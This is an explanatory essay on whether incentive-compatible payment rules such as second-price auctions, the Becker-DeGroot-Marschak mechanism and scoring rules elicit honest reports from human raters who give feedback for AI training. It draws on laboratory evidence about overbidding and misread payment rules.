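# Do truth-eliciting mechanisms still work when the people giving AI feedback misunderstand them?

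## What does it mean for a payment rule to make honesty pay?

A truth-eliciting mechanism is a payment rule under which people earn most by reporting honestly. Economists have been designing such rules for more than sixty years, for situations where one person needs information that only another has, such as what a painting is worth to a bidder or how likely a forecaster thinks rain is. The best-known rules are mathematically sound, but in experiments many people still report something other than the truth, often, it seems, because they misunderstand how the rule pays them.

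This matters to AI developers because they train their models partly on human judgements. People paid to supply these judgements are called raters, and they usually choose the better of two answers written by a model. Few researchers have tried truth-eliciting mechanisms on raters. Most of the evidence comes from economics experiments, often with students, and applying those findings to raters requires a further argument.

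### From a rater's choice to a trained model

Developers use raters' choices to train AI models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents as a system of three parts. First, a rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks one. Developers then use many such picks to train a reward model, which scores answers by predicting which ones people prefer. Finally, they train the AI to write answers that score well, with a penalty for straying too far from the model they started with. At this last stage the AI learns from the reward model's predictions rather than directly from raters, so a consistent bias in the raters' picks can end up in the finished model.

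Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the main intuition for asking people to compare answers rather than mark them out of ten: people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. The chosen answer need not be right, only better than the other one. Many interfaces also record how much better it is, on a scale of five or eight points, though developers commonly reduce this to a win or loss before they fit the reward model.

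Human comparisons probably play a smaller part in training AI models now than they did a few years ago. According to *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026), OpenAI's InstructGPT used a single pipeline in 2022, in which a reward model trained on human comparisons guided all the reinforcement learning. By 2025 the main focus had moved to training on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics, and in 2026 several developers train a batch of specialist models and merge them into one. Some teams collect no new human comparisons. For example, *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, uses an existing public reward model instead.

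The largest companies still use human raters. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists human-preference data among the training data for the Gemini 3 Pro family. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that it engages workers through outside platforms for "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. According to Lambert, the balance between human and AI-generated preferences in the latest models is unknown, and as of 2026 no developer of an open model has released both its full human preference data and its collection methods.

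### How a report goes wrong

Suppose a rater picks answer B, although she would think answer A much better if she read both. She may have clicked at random to save time, without reading the answers. Or she may have read them and preferred A, but picked B because her bonus depended on agreeing with other raters, and she expected them to fall for B's confident tone. Or she may have preferred A and would have earned the most by saying so, but picked B because she misunderstood how her pay depended on her report.

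A developer who sees only the record cannot tell these cases apart, and they need different remedies. Developers can catch idle raters with golden questions, which are test items with known answers mixed into the normal work. They can deal with calculated misreporting by changing the rule so that lying doesn't pay, which is the purpose of a truth-eliciting mechanism. Neither remedy helps with a rater who misreads the rule, so even a correctly designed mechanism can fail. She is already making an effort, and the rule already favours the truth. A bigger bonus may only push her harder towards the report she wrongly believes pays best.

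Economists call one form of misunderstanding game-form misconception, or mistaking the rules of one mechanism for those of another. For example, in an auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, a bidder with this misconception bids as though she would have to pay her own. Bull, Courty and colleagues, in *Failure of the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak Mechanism in Inexperienced Subjects*, credit the idea to Cason and Plott, who proposed it in 2014 as an alternative to explanations based on unusual preferences.

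That alternative matters because some people understand a rule but want something its designers did not plan for. A cautious participant might knowingly give up a little expected pay to be sure of a decent result either way, which economists call hedging. Her report is as false as the confused participant's, but explaining the rule more clearly would not change it.

### What a proof of incentive compatibility leaves out

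A payment rule is incentive compatible if, in theory, people do best for themselves by reporting honestly. In the strongest version, honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning it is at least as good as any other action no matter what everyone else does. The standard example is bidding one's true value in a second-price auction, where a bidder doesn't need to guess what her rivals will do. Rules that pay people by comparing their reports usually meet a weaker condition, under which honesty is best as long as the others are honest too.

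Flat pay, a fixed payment that does not depend on what the rater reports, meets a loose reading of the definition because the rater loses nothing by telling the truth. But it also gives her no financial reason to be honest, so even a small incentive to misreport, such as getting home earlier, can change what she reports. Designers therefore look for rules under which the honest report earns strictly more than any other.

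A worked case shows what such a proof establishes. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, studied the binarized scoring rule, which pays for a stated probability in chances of winning a fixed prize. In their experiment a random draw selects a red or a blue urn, and a participant states the chance, q, that the urn is red. If it is red, she wins $8 with probability 1 − (1 − q)². If it is blue, she wins with probability 1 − q². Write p for the true chance of red. Her overall chance of the prize is then

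p[1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − p)[1 − q²] = 1 − p + p² − (q − p)².

Her report enters only through the last term, which costs her something whenever q differs from p. So she does best by reporting exactly p. Here are the figures when red has an 80 percent chance:

| Stated chance of red | Chance of prize if red | Chance of prize if blue | Overall chance, correctly weighted | Plain average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
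| 1.0 | 100% | 0% | 80% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 99% | 19% | 83% | 59% |
| 0.8 | 96% | 36% | 84% | 66% |
| 0.7 | 91% | 51% | 83% | 71% |
| 0.6 | 84% | 64% | 80% | 74% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

A participant who weights the two chances by 80 and 20 finds that reporting 0.8 is best. One who forgets that red is four times as likely as blue, and averages the two chances equally, finds that 0.5 is best. She reports 0.5 and believes she has done well. She will not learn much from experience either, because the values in the correctly weighted column change very little near the maximum. Reporting 0.7 instead of 0.8 lowers her overall chance by only one percentage point.

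A proof of incentive compatibility shows that the honest report has the highest payoff under the actual payment rule. Predicting how people will behave requires the further assumption that they believe honesty pays best. They need not know every payoff exactly, and they may simply take someone's word for it, but if they believe a different report pays best, the proof does not predict what they will do.

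Economists have relaxed a different assumption, about what people want. As Danz and colleagues recount, early rules for eliciting beliefs were incentive compatible only for people indifferent to risk, whereas the binarized rule works for anyone who wants the highest overall chance of winning the prize. But it doesn't help someone who gets that chance wrong.

The favoured approach in economics more broadly also assumes that people do whatever best serves their interests, according to *Behavioral Incentive Compatibility and Empirically Informed Welfare Analysis* (Rees-Jones, 2024). The paper describes a growing body of work that allows for mistakes, including false beliefs about the decision at hand. In one case from that work, a health plan at a large US firm became worse than another whatever happened to the employee's health, yet many employees stayed in it. Inertia seems a likelier cause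 than misreading, but the case shows that people can pass over an option that is better in every circumstance.

### Two tests with real people

Behavioural incentive compatibility also requires that real people report honestly when shown the incentives. (Rees-Jones uses the phrase somewhat differently, for models in which people pursue their incentives imperfectly.) Danz and colleagues propose two conditions for it, which they call weak.

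One condition is that people should report more honestly when they know more about the incentives. To test this, the experimenters told every participant that an accurate report gave the best chance of the prize. They showed one group the exact chances attached to each report and showed another group no figures. If the incentives keep people honest, the group that saw the chances should be more honest. If people report truthfully only when the figures are hidden, something else is producing the honesty, perhaps trust in the experimenter or habit.

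The other condition doesn't ask about beliefs. Participants see a fixed probability for red and a list of paired chances, much like the second and third columns of the table above, and pick the pair they want. Most of them should pick the pair that is best in theory. *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024), a review of many such experiments, calls this a direct test and calls tests of behaviour inside the mechanism indirect.

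The first test requires only an improvement of any size and the second only a bare majority, but the binarized scoring rule failed both with undergraduates in Pittsburgh. Confusion over what the experimenter means by a belief can't explain a failure on the direct test. Hedging could still explain a failure on either test, since a participant may knowingly prefer the safer pair. To separate hedging from miscalculation, Danz and colleagues gave another group a calculator that combined the two chances into one overall figure. The calculator should reduce false reports caused by miscalculation but not those caused by deliberate hedging.

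### Knowing the true answer

The experimenters could count false reports only because they had set the true answer themselves. They told each participant that red had, for instance, an eight-in-ten chance, so the honest report was 80 percent. Economists call this an induced value, meaning a value or probability that the experimenter fixes in order to measure misreports against it. In an auction experiment, the experimenter usually does this by promising to buy the item back from the winner for a stated sum, which becomes what the item is worth to her.

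Danz and colleagues based their main analysis on participants' first reports, made before any balls were drawn from the urn. Participants also revised their estimates after seeing draws, but errors in those later reports might reflect poor updating rather than the effect of pay. The method assumes that participants understood that the stated probability was the true one, and Danz and colleagues note that calling a report false does not establish this.

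A developer who collects feedback on AI answers has no such number. If a rater says she prefers a warm, rambling explanation to a terse one, the developer has no record to check whether she is reporting her taste truthfully. Golden questions help only where an answer is clearly right or wrong, and developers need preferences most where no answer is clearly right or wrong. Lambert's 2026 lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* gives the examples of which poem is better and which tone is kinder. He adds that preferences drift during and after the rating work and depend on how the question is framed. If so, there may be no single, fixed preference for a report to match.

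A developer could still check whether raters understand a payment rule without knowing their real opinions, by giving them the bare incentives with a made-up probability and seeing what they pick. It could also show the payment details to a random half of its raters. If the two halves then reported differently, knowing the rule would be affecting their reports, although the developer would not learn which half was closer to the truth. Neither check can establish whether a particular rater was honest about a particular pair of answers, which is why the argument about raters relies so heavily on induced-value experiments on other people.

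### Which mechanism for which report

A rater's simplest possible report is a choice of A over B. A developer may want more information, and the suitable mechanism depends on what the developer wants to know.

| What the rater reports | Mechanism | How payment works | What the rater has to grasp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of preference: how much it is worth to get answer A instead of B | Second-price auction | The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid | Her bid affects whether she wins, but not what she pays if she does |
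| Strength of preference | Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism (BDM) | A random draw sets the price, and her stated price decides whether she trades at it | Naming a different price cannot get her a better deal |
| Probability: how likely it is that answer A is correct | Proper scoring rule | A formula pays for the stated probability once the outcome is known, and her expected pay is highest if she states her belief | How to weigh the payoffs under each outcome |
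| Judgement with no known answer | Peer prediction | Pay depends on how her report relates to other raters' reports | What honest reports from others would look like, and that others are giving them |
| Say over the final model | Charges for influence | She pays more the further her reports move the result | The charge outweighs what she would gain by exaggerating |

Some mechanisms in the table fit AI feedback less well than others. Raters do not usually buy the answers they judge, so a developer who wanted to use an auction or BDM would first have to create something for them to trade. A scoring rule needs an outcome to score reports against, so it can be used for factual claims but not for poems.

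## Why do people bid too much in second-price auctions?

In a second-price auction, bids are sealed and the winner pays the second-highest bid. The economist William Vickrey showed in 1961 that bidding exactly what the item is worth to the bidder is a dominant strategy. In experiments, most bids are higher than that, and participants can keep overbidding for dozens of rounds.

### Why a bidder should bid her value

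Suppose an item is worth 10 to a bidder, and she considers bidding 13 to improve her chances. If the best rival bid is 8, she wins and pays 8 whether she bids 10 or 13. If the best rival bid is 12, she loses the auction and pays nothing by bidding 10, but by bidding 13 she wins and pays 12, which is 2 more than the item is worth to her. Bidding too little doesn't help either, as the last column shows.

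| Best rival bid | She bids 10 | She bids 13 | She bids 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Wins, gains 5 | Wins, gains 5 | Wins, gains 5 |
| 8 | Wins, gains 2 | Wins, gains 2 | Does not win, gains 0 |
| 12 | Does not win, gains 0 | Wins, loses 2 | Does not win, gains 0 |
| 15 | Does not win, gains 0 | Does not win, gains 0 | Does not win, gains 0 |

The general proof uses v for her value, b for her bid and r for the highest rival bid. She gets v − r if she wins and nothing if she loses, and she can't control r. She wants to win when r is below v and lose when r is above v, and bidding v achieves that. Bidding higher changes the result only when r is between v and b, and then she wins at a loss of r − v. Bidding lower changes the result only when r is between b and v, and then she misses a gain of v − r. This holds however many rivals she has, whatever they bid and however she feels about risk.

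### How much people overbid

Experimenters banned bids above value in the early laboratory auctions that seemed to confirm the theory, as *Independent Private Value Auctions* (Kagel and Levin, 1993) points out. *Information Impact and Allocation Rules in Auctions with Affiliated Private Values* (Levin, Kagel and Harstad, 1987) found that prices in second-price auctions were persistently above the predicted level, by about 11 percent on average. "Affiliated" means that when one bidder's value is high, her rivals' values are likely to be high too. Each bidder still knew her own value, so the proof above applied.

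For their own experiment, Kagel and Levin recruited business and economics students at the University of Houston, who bid in groups of five or ten. In each round, every participant received a value drawn at random between $0 and $28.30. The winner earned her value minus the price, and the others earned nothing. Participants started with $10 to cover any losses, and after each round they saw every bid beside the bidder's value. About 62 percent of bids were above value, 30 percent were at value (within five cents) and 8 percent were below. Overbidding was somewhat more common in groups of five (67 percent of bids) than in groups of ten (58 percent).

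These bids were about a dollar too high on average and rose by almost exactly one dollar for each extra dollar of value, so most of the overbidding was in effect a fixed markup.

A later reanalysis of the 1993 data found that the auctions became more efficient over time, meaning that items went more reliably to the people who valued them most, even though participants overbid just as often as before. Efficiency improved because their markups became more alike. Suppose two people value an item at 10 and 8. If both add 1, they bid 11 and 9, and the person who values the item more wins, though she pays 9 instead of 8. If only the person with the lower value overbids, and she adds 3, she wins with a bid of 11.

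People can also bid too little. Economists ran second-price auctions with people who had traded extensively on eBay, where the format is similar, and assigned each of them a value for the item. Those with experience as buyers tended to bid too much, and those with experience as sellers tended to bid too little. These errors roughly cancelled out, so the average bid was close to the average value, as it would be if everyone had bid truthfully. But the auctions captured much less of the possible gain than earlier laboratory auctions had.

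### The illusion of a free extra chance

Levin and colleagues suggested that people overbid because they think a higher bid improves their chances at no real cost, since they will pay only the second-highest bid. A higher bid does win more often, and the winner usually pays less than her own bid. But bidders overlook that the extra auctions they win by bidding above their value are exactly the ones in which the price is above that value.

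Experience does little to correct the mistake. In Kagel and Levin's groups of five, winners lost money only about a quarter of the time. A participant's chance of a loss in any round was about 5 percent in those groups and 2.6 percent in groups of ten. Overbidders who won usually made a profit, so the results mostly seemed to support their reasoning. Only 2 of 21 participants bid their exact value in at least the last five rounds, and there was no sign that a loss led anyone to bid honestly for the rest of the session.

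If people overbid because the losses are small, larger losses should change how they bid. *Optimistic Irrationality and Overbidding in Private Value Auctions* (Georganas, Levin and McGee, 2017) tested this with students at Ohio State University, who each played 60 auctions with values between 0 and 100. The experimenters multiplied any loss by 1, 0.1 or 20, and told participants whenever the multiplier changed. Someone who bids her value can never make a loss, so the multiplier should not affect anyone who understands the proof.

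The size of the losses greatly affected how much participants overbid. In one set of three-bidder auctions, they bid 2.8 above value on average with ordinary losses, 7.5 above when losses shrank to a tenth, and 1.1 above when losses became twenty times as large. Their bids shifted as soon as the loss multiplier changed, before they had experienced the new losses. Other participants faced the twentyfold losses in the middle of the session. Their average overbid fell from 4.0 to 2.3, then rose to 4.6 once losses became small. If they had discovered that honest bidding was best, they would have had no reason to return to overbidding.

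Participants seem to have weighed the benefits of a higher bid against its risks and misjudged the balance slightly. Georganas and colleagues model this mistake as an underestimate of the price. When a bidder with value x bids b and wins at a price between the two, she should expect to pay roughly (x + b)/2, but in the model she expects to pay less. With a value of 10 and a bid of 13, her true average loss in such cases is 1.5, but if she underestimates the payment by 5 percent, she expects to lose about 0.9. If she also slightly overestimates how close her rivals' values are to her own, the model predicts that she will bid 5 percent above her value with ordinary losses, nearly 10 percent above when losses are cut to a tenth, and half a percent above when they are multiplied by twenty.

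Heavier penalties brought bids closer to values on average, but they also bankrupted more people who had not yet learned to be careful. In the sessions that began with twentyfold losses, 10 of 51 participants went bankrupt, nearly all in the first ten rounds. Only 2 of 99 went bankrupt in the sessions that began with ordinary losses.

### Enjoyment, spite and confusion with another auction

Perhaps overbidders understand the rule and enjoy winning. Suppose winning gives a bidder pleasure worth U, and the experimenter multiplies losses by β. If she wins at a price r above her value v, she gets U − β(r − v), which is positive as long as r is below v + U/β. Her best bid is therefore v + U/β. This would explain a markup that is the same at every value but shrinks as penalties grow. Georganas and colleagues found that a model of this kind fitted the bids slightly better overall than their own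 model did.

The sizes don't match well, though. U would have to be 2.8 to explain a markup of 2.8 with ordinary losses. When losses fell to a tenth, the markup should then have been 28, or a little less because the experimenters capped bids at 100, but it was 7.5. A more basic difficulty, raised by both Georganas and colleagues and Kagel and Levin, is that the enjoyment would have to be stronger in sealed-bid auctions than in open ones, where people barely overbid.

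Spite may also lead people to overbid, since a bidder who expects to lose can still raise the price the winner pays. This is least risky for people with low values, who are unlikely to win by accident. But Kagel and Levin found that markups did not depend on value, and in the Ohio auctions only 12 of the 867 bids between 95 and 100 came from people with values in the bottom quarter. Spite may matter more when people know about their rivals. Georganas and colleagues describe an experiment by Cooper and Fang in which participants could learn something about a rival's value, and those who knew that their rival's value was well above their own overbid by more.

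Game-form misconception seems an unlikely cause of overbidding. Someone who mistook the auction for one in which the winner pays her own bid would bid below her value, since she could not profit by bidding her value or more. When Kagel and Levin also ran auctions with that rule, about 90 percent of bids were below value. When they made the winner pay the third-highest bid, a rule under which bidders should in theory bid above value, 85 to 90 percent of bids were above it. Participants evidently noticed the price rule and adjusted their bids in the right direction, though not by exactly the right amount.

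### The same auction with a clock

In an ascending clock auction, the price rises and each bidder decides when to drop out. The last one left wins and pays the price at which her final rival quit. A bidder who plans to quit at 10 wins in the same cases, and pays the same price, as if she had submitted a sealed bid of 10 in a second-price auction. Theorists therefore treat the two formats as equivalent, provided bidders don't react to one another's exits.

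People behave very differently in clock auctions. In the 1987 experiment, according to Kagel and Levin, bidders overbid for a few rounds and then settled on quitting when the price reached their value. The feedback is clearer, because anyone who stays in beyond her value and wins is certain to lose money. The decision is also easier, because at each price she only has to decide whether to stay in.

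Li (2017) formalized this intuition in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*. A strategy is obviously dominant if, from the first point where it differs from an alternative, its worst possible result is at least as good as the alternative's best possible result. A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof if every participant has such a strategy.

If a bidder values an item at $10, she might choose between sealed bids of $10 and $11. At worst, a bid of $10 loses and she gets nothing. At best, a bid of $11 wins for as little as, say, $1, and she gains $9. The higher bid looks tempting when she compares these two outcomes, but a bid of $10 would also have won at $1. To notice this, she has to compare the two bids at each possible price separately, which economists call contingent reasoning. A sealed-bid second-price auction is therefore strategy-proof but not obviously strategy-proof.

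Now suppose she is in a clock auction and the price has reached $7. If she quits, she gets nothing. If she stays in and plans to quit at $10, the worst she can get is also nothing. Once the price passes $10, quitting still gives her nothing, while staying in can give her only nothing or a loss. At every price, she can see what to do without comparing her choices case by case. Li proved that a strategy is obviously dominant exactly when a person can recognise it as dominant by knowing which results each choice might lead to, even if she cannot reason case by case.

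Li then compared three pairs of mechanisms in the laboratory. Both mechanisms in each pair had a dominant strategy and should have produced the same outcomes, but only one was obviously strategy-proof. In all three pairs, participants played the dominant strategy significantly more often in the obviously strategy-proof mechanism, and the difference remained after five rounds with feedback. In a later essay, *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024), Li explains that the only obviously strategy-proof ways to sell an item are essentially ascending auctions and their close relatives, so rewording the instructions of a sealed-bid auction cannot make it obviously strategy-proof.

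### What the clock teaches

It is less certain that obviousness in this sense is what improves people's bids. Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2022), in *Obviousness around the clock*, noted that a clock auction differs from a sealed-bid auction in several ways at once. They repeated Li's auctions with students in Berlin and added versions in between. In one, participants submitted sealed bids and then watched a clock play out the result, unable to change anything. In another, they bid live but could not see how many rivals remained. After the first three rounds, the improvement from sealed bids to a full clock auction broke down like this:

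| Step | Share of the improvement |
|---|---|
| Watching a clock after submitting a sealed bid | About 50% |
| Bidding live on the clock | 12%, not statistically significant |
| Seeing live how many rivals remain | Almost 40% |

Only live bidding makes the dominant strategy obvious by Li's definition, but it contributed least. It helped in the first round, when participants bid too low in every format but live bidders did so by much less. By the second round, people who had only watched a clock had caught up.

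*Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (2026) offers an explanation for the passive clock. In a sealed-bid auction, the bidder submits a single number, and nothing leads her to compare it with another. A rising price draws her attention to whether going one step higher would leave her better or worse off. This fits the Berlin data, in which Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch found that, after seeing a clock, people bid as though they were deciding step by step whether to go higher.

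The Berlin results also show that people can learn to overbid. Participants in the plain sealed-bid auctions at first bid too little and then overshot, until about 40 percent of their bids were more than €1 above value. In the other formats that share stayed below 20 percent. The sealed-bid participants' errors shrank with practice, but by the tenth round their overbids outnumbered their underbids three to one. Among participants who watched a clock without seeing rivals leave, underbids were about twice as common as overbids.

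Harstad (2000), in *Dominant Strategy Adoption, Efficiency, and Bidders' Experience with Pricing Rules*, found that people who had taken part in an ascending auction bid significantly closer to their values in later sealed-bid auctions, whereas people with earlier experience of second-price auctions continued to overbid. Harstad also tested a sealed version in which bidders marked each price on a list as acceptable or not. According to Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch, these bidders underbid by widely varying amounts, and practice with the list helped less than practice with an ascending auction. Breaking the decision into yes-or-no questions was apparently not enough without the feedback of watching the price pass one's value.

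### If raters had to bid

None of these bidders were judging AI answers, but a developer could ask raters to bid for the right to use the answer they prefer, and treat each bid as a measure of how strongly they prefer it. Honest bids would provably pay best, but raters might well not notice. If they added a fixed markup, as the Houston students did, they would exaggerate their weakest preferences most, proportionally. With a $1 markup, a preference worth 50 cents would look three times as strong as it is, while one worth $10 would look only 10% stronger.

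Hiring more raters would not solve this, because averaging tends to cancel random errors but not a shared tendency to bid too high. Practice rounds could make the problem worse if they taught raters to overbid, as they seem to have done in Berlin. The developer could measure the usual markup in auctions with induced values and subtract it, but the eBay traders' errors ran in opposite directions depending on whether they were used to buying or selling, so one correction might not suit everyone. Removing the competition between raters, as BDM does, would not be enough either, because raters would still have to reason case by case to see why honesty is in their interest.

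## Does the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak mechanism reveal what something is worth to people?

Becker, DeGroot and Marschak published their mechanism in 1964, and experimenters still use it widely to find out what a good is worth to one person. It resembles a second-price auction in which a random draw replaces the rival bidders. In several experiments with items of known value, only a small minority of participants named the right price.

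### Selling at a random price

Suppose a participant owns a card that the experimenter will redeem for €5. She writes down the lowest price she would accept for it. The experimenter then draws a random price between €0 and €8. If the drawn price is at least as high as hers, she sells the card at the drawn price. Otherwise, she keeps the card and redeems it for €5.

She does best by asking for €5, for the same reason that a bidder in a second-price auction does best by bidding her value. If she asks for €6 and the draw is €5.70, she keeps a €5 card when she could have had €5.70. If she asks for €4 and the draw is €4.30, she sells a €5 card for €4.30. If the draw falls outside the gap between her price and €5, the result is the same as if she had asked for €5.

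To see what an error costs, write v for the card's value, a for her asking price and M for the highest possible draw. If she asks too much, it matters only when the draw lands between v and a. With prices drawn evenly from 0 to M, this happens with probability (a − v)/M, and she then misses out on (a − v)/2 on average. Her expected loss is therefore

(a − v)² / 2M,

and the same formula holds if she asks too little. Asking €6 for the €5 card costs her about 6 cents, out of the €5.56 that an honest seller earns on average. She would hardly notice the loss, but anyone relying on her price would have a figure that is 20 percent too high.

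### A card worth two dollars

*Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition of the BDM Method* (Cason and Plott, 2012; final version published 2014) tested BDM with an induced value by giving each student a card they could exchange for $2. Each student wrote an offer price on the front, then uncovered a posted price on the back. Only 16.7 percent of first offers came within five cents of $2, according to Drichoutis and Nayga, who later ran a similar experiment in *Game form recognition in preference elicitation, cognitive abilities and cognitive load* (2020).

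The errors did not look random. Cason and Plott concluded that some students took BDM for a first-price auction, in which the lowest offer wins and the seller receives the price she asked for. What some of the students said they should receive fitted this reading. A seller who believes it has good reason to ask for more than the card is worth, since otherwise she would expect to make no profit by selling. Here is what she would earn on average from the €5 card under each rule:

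| Asking price | Average earnings under BDM | Average earnings if she received her own price |
|---|---|---|
| €4.00 | €5.50 | €4.50 |
| €5.00 | €5.56 | €5.00 |
| €6.00 | €5.50 | €5.25 |
| €6.50 | €5.42 | €5.28 |
| €8.00 | €5.00 | €5.00 |

Under the rule she has in mind, her best price is €6.50, halfway between the card's value and the highest possible draw. Using a statistical model, Cason and Plott estimated about a 65 percent chance that a choice came from this kind of misreading.

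Economists often find that people demand more money to give something up than they would pay to get it, and many take this as evidence that owning a thing changes how much people value it. But a first-price misreading, in which people expect to receive or pay the price they name, would produce the same gap. Someone who values an item at €5 would ask for €6.50 if she were selling it and offer only €2.50 if she were buying it. An economist who saw those prices might conclude that ownership had more than doubled the item's value to her, though it was worth €5 to her in both cases. Cason and Plott warned that mistakes of this kind "can masquerade as having been produced by non-standard preferences".

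### Did they really mistake it for another auction?

Bull and colleagues tested this explanation by having participants sell cards under both BDM and first-price auction rules. Someone who misprices the card because she takes BDM for a first-price auction should do well in an actual first-price auction, where her reading is correct. The study broadly replicated the original result, with even fewer accurate offers, but behaviour in the first-price auction did not match this prediction. The researchers concluded that, at a minimum, people must also be making other mistakes.

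Drichoutis and Nayga do report one result that points to confusion between the two rules. Participants who saw the tasks side by side treated them as the same, even though the experimenters had warned them that the tasks differed. People who confuse the two rules may not have a good strategy for either.

Drichoutis and Nayga asked whether mental strain makes the misreading more common. They gave 269 students in Athens a €5 card each to sell, with prices drawn between €0 and €8. About half sold under BDM and the rest under the first-price rule. While deciding, each student had to remember either one letter or six.

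When students had one letter to remember, 15 percent of offers under BDM were within 20 cents of €5 and 2 percent were within 26 cents of €6.50. When they had six letters, the shares were 5 percent and 11 percent. People choosing prices blindly between €0 and €8 would land in those ranges about 5 percent and 6.5 percent of the time, so random choice could explain part of the apparent shift towards the first-price misreading. In Drichoutis and Nayga's statistical model of the offers, students under heavy strain hardly responded to the payoffs, as if they were picking at random.

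The statistics are less decisive than that sounds. In the model, a first-price misreading accounted for nearly all the choices made under heavy strain if the students were indifferent to risk, but almost none if they were fairly cautious. Drichoutis and Nayga favour the second result because earlier surveys of many of the same students suggested that they were cautious. But when they reanalysed Cason and Plott's data, the estimate of about 65 percent hardly changed whatever they assumed about risk. The American students may have misread the rule in a way that the Greek students did not.

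After the posted price appeared, students who thought they had sold the card wrote down how much they expected to receive. In 96 of 113 cases under BDM they correctly named the posted price, and in 8 they named their own offer. Some may have worked this out only after choosing a price, but many people still seem able to state how BDM pays them without seeing what that implies for the price they should ask.

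Before the selling task, the students took a 60-item test of abstract reasoning. Among those with low scores, the strain of remembering six letters increased errors under BDM, measured as a percentage of the correct price, by about 17.5 percentage points. It had no clear effect on those with the highest scores. It also had no clear effect on anyone selling under the first-price rule, which suggests that BDM is harder to think through.

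### The effort of seeing the incentives

Martin and Muñoz-Rodriguez (2019), in *Misperceiving Mechanisms*, offer a more general account, in which people see a rule's incentives unclearly and need mental effort to see them better. A designer can reduce mistakes by raising the stakes, which makes the effort more worthwhile, or by making the incentives easier to see. In their model, the second approach works more reliably.

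To test it, they kept the BDM rule the same but spelled out what each action would pay in each possible case. The published version, *Cognitive costs and misperceived incentives* (2022), reports that this improved people's understanding more than raising the benefits did, and as much as learning from feedback did. They argue that ownership, anchoring on the highest possible price and a habit of asking high would not explain the improvement, because the rule never changed.

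Misunderstanding does not explain everything either. Bartling, Engl and Weber (2015), in *Game Form Misconceptions Are Not Necessary*, randomly made people buyers or sellers and used a version of BDM that showed who had understood it. Participants counted as understanding it if they priced an item of known value sensibly and identified the payoffs from their choices. Even in this group, sellers asked for clearly more than buyers would pay. Mistakes can pass for unusual preferences, but some of those preferences seem to be real, and better instructions would not remove them.

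### Practice and price lists

People improve with a single round of practice, but most still miss. These are the shares of offers within five cents of the card's value:

| Experiment | Card's value | First offer | Second offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cason and Plott | $2 | 16.7% | 31.1% |
| Bull and colleagues | $2 | 7.9% | 13.5% |
| Drichoutis and Nayga, one letter to remember | €5 | 7.6% | 16.7% |

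Five cents is a strict standard when an error costs so little. Späth (2023) gave people an item worth either 30 or 60 units of experimental money. Few named the best price, but people with the more valuable item asked for more. This suggests that BDM can show which of two things people value more, even if the amounts are unreliable. Späth also cites a 2021 experiment by Burchardi and colleagues in which about 86 percent of bids were rational, so BDM need not fail as badly as it did in the card experiments.

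A price list turns the single hard question into many easy ones. *Explaining the BDM—or Any Random Binary Choice Elicitation Mechanism—to Subjects* (Healy, 2020) illustrates this with a cheeseburger. The participant imagines 2,000 questions, in which she chooses between the cheeseburger and one cent, then the cheeseburger and two cents, and so on up to $20. The experimenter will pick one question at random and give her whatever she chose. If she lied on that question, she gets the option she likes less. To save time, she names the amount at which she would switch from the cheeseburger to the money, and the experimenter fills in her answers.

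This is a form of BDM in which the randomly chosen row serves as the drawn price. But the reason for honesty is easier to see, and because the participant never owns the cheeseburger, the list should also avoid any effect of ownership. Honesty is best as long as she never prefers one gamble to another that would give her a better result whichever row came up. However, Healy mentions an experiment in which people misreported when they saw a whole list on one screen but answered truthfully when each row had its own screen, possibly because they treated the list as one large decision. Separate screens are hardly practical for 2,000 rows, and in *PJ's Elicitation Toolbox* Healy recommends letting people type in a number and having the computer fill in a scrolling list.

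The evidence that any of these changes improves accuracy is mixed. Brown, Liu and Tsoi's *Is There a Better Way to Elicit Valuations than the BDM?* compared ordinary BDM with three alternatives in a laboratory where people sold items of known value. The first was a falling price clock, which makes honesty obviously dominant in Li's sense. The second spelled out the payoffs case by case, much as Martin and Muñoz-Rodriguez had done. The third was a price list that people went through step by step as the price fell. Neither the clock nor the spelled-out payoffs gave more accurate values than ordinary BDM. The list seemed to reduce misreadings of the rule but did not improve overall accuracy, perhaps because people who stop following the wrong strategy don't automatically find the right one. A list looks like a sensible default for developers, but it would be unwise to rely on it for accurate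 amounts.

### Not knowing what it is worth

Everyone in the card experiments knew what the card was worth. For most goods, people have to work that out, and the range of possible prices can then affect their answers. In *The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak Mechanism is not Generally Incentive-Compatible in Practice*, sellers' stated prices tended to depend on the highest price that could be drawn, even though the honest price doesn't depend on it.

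A first-price misreading would have this effect, because a seller who asks for the midpoint between her value and the top of the range will ask for 50 cents more whenever the top rises by a dollar. *On the Reliability of the BDM Mechanism* describes another explanation, taken from earlier research, in which the range of prices briefly changes how much the person wants the item.

*The Role of Cognitive Costs in Eliciting Valuations* explains how BDM can mismeasure value even when people understand it and have stable tastes. In its model, a person is unsure what something is worth to her and can learn this only by thinking, and how hard she should think depends on which prices are likely. Suppose it is worth between $0 and $2 to her, and nearly all the possible prices are above $5. Thinking harder would almost never change whether she should buy, so she may as well give a rough guess. *Eliciting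 Informed Preferences* (2025) also shows that when becoming informed takes effort, BDM can poorly estimate how people would value something if they were informed.

Someone comparing AI answers has to read them to become informed. Suppose a better answer is equally likely to be worth $1 or $3 to a rater, and she can find out which only by reading both answers closely. If prices run evenly from $0 to $10, she could skip the reading, state a value of $2 and lose 5 cents on average. Few people would study two long answers for 5 cents, even if they understood BDM perfectly.

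### What would a rater pay for the better answer?

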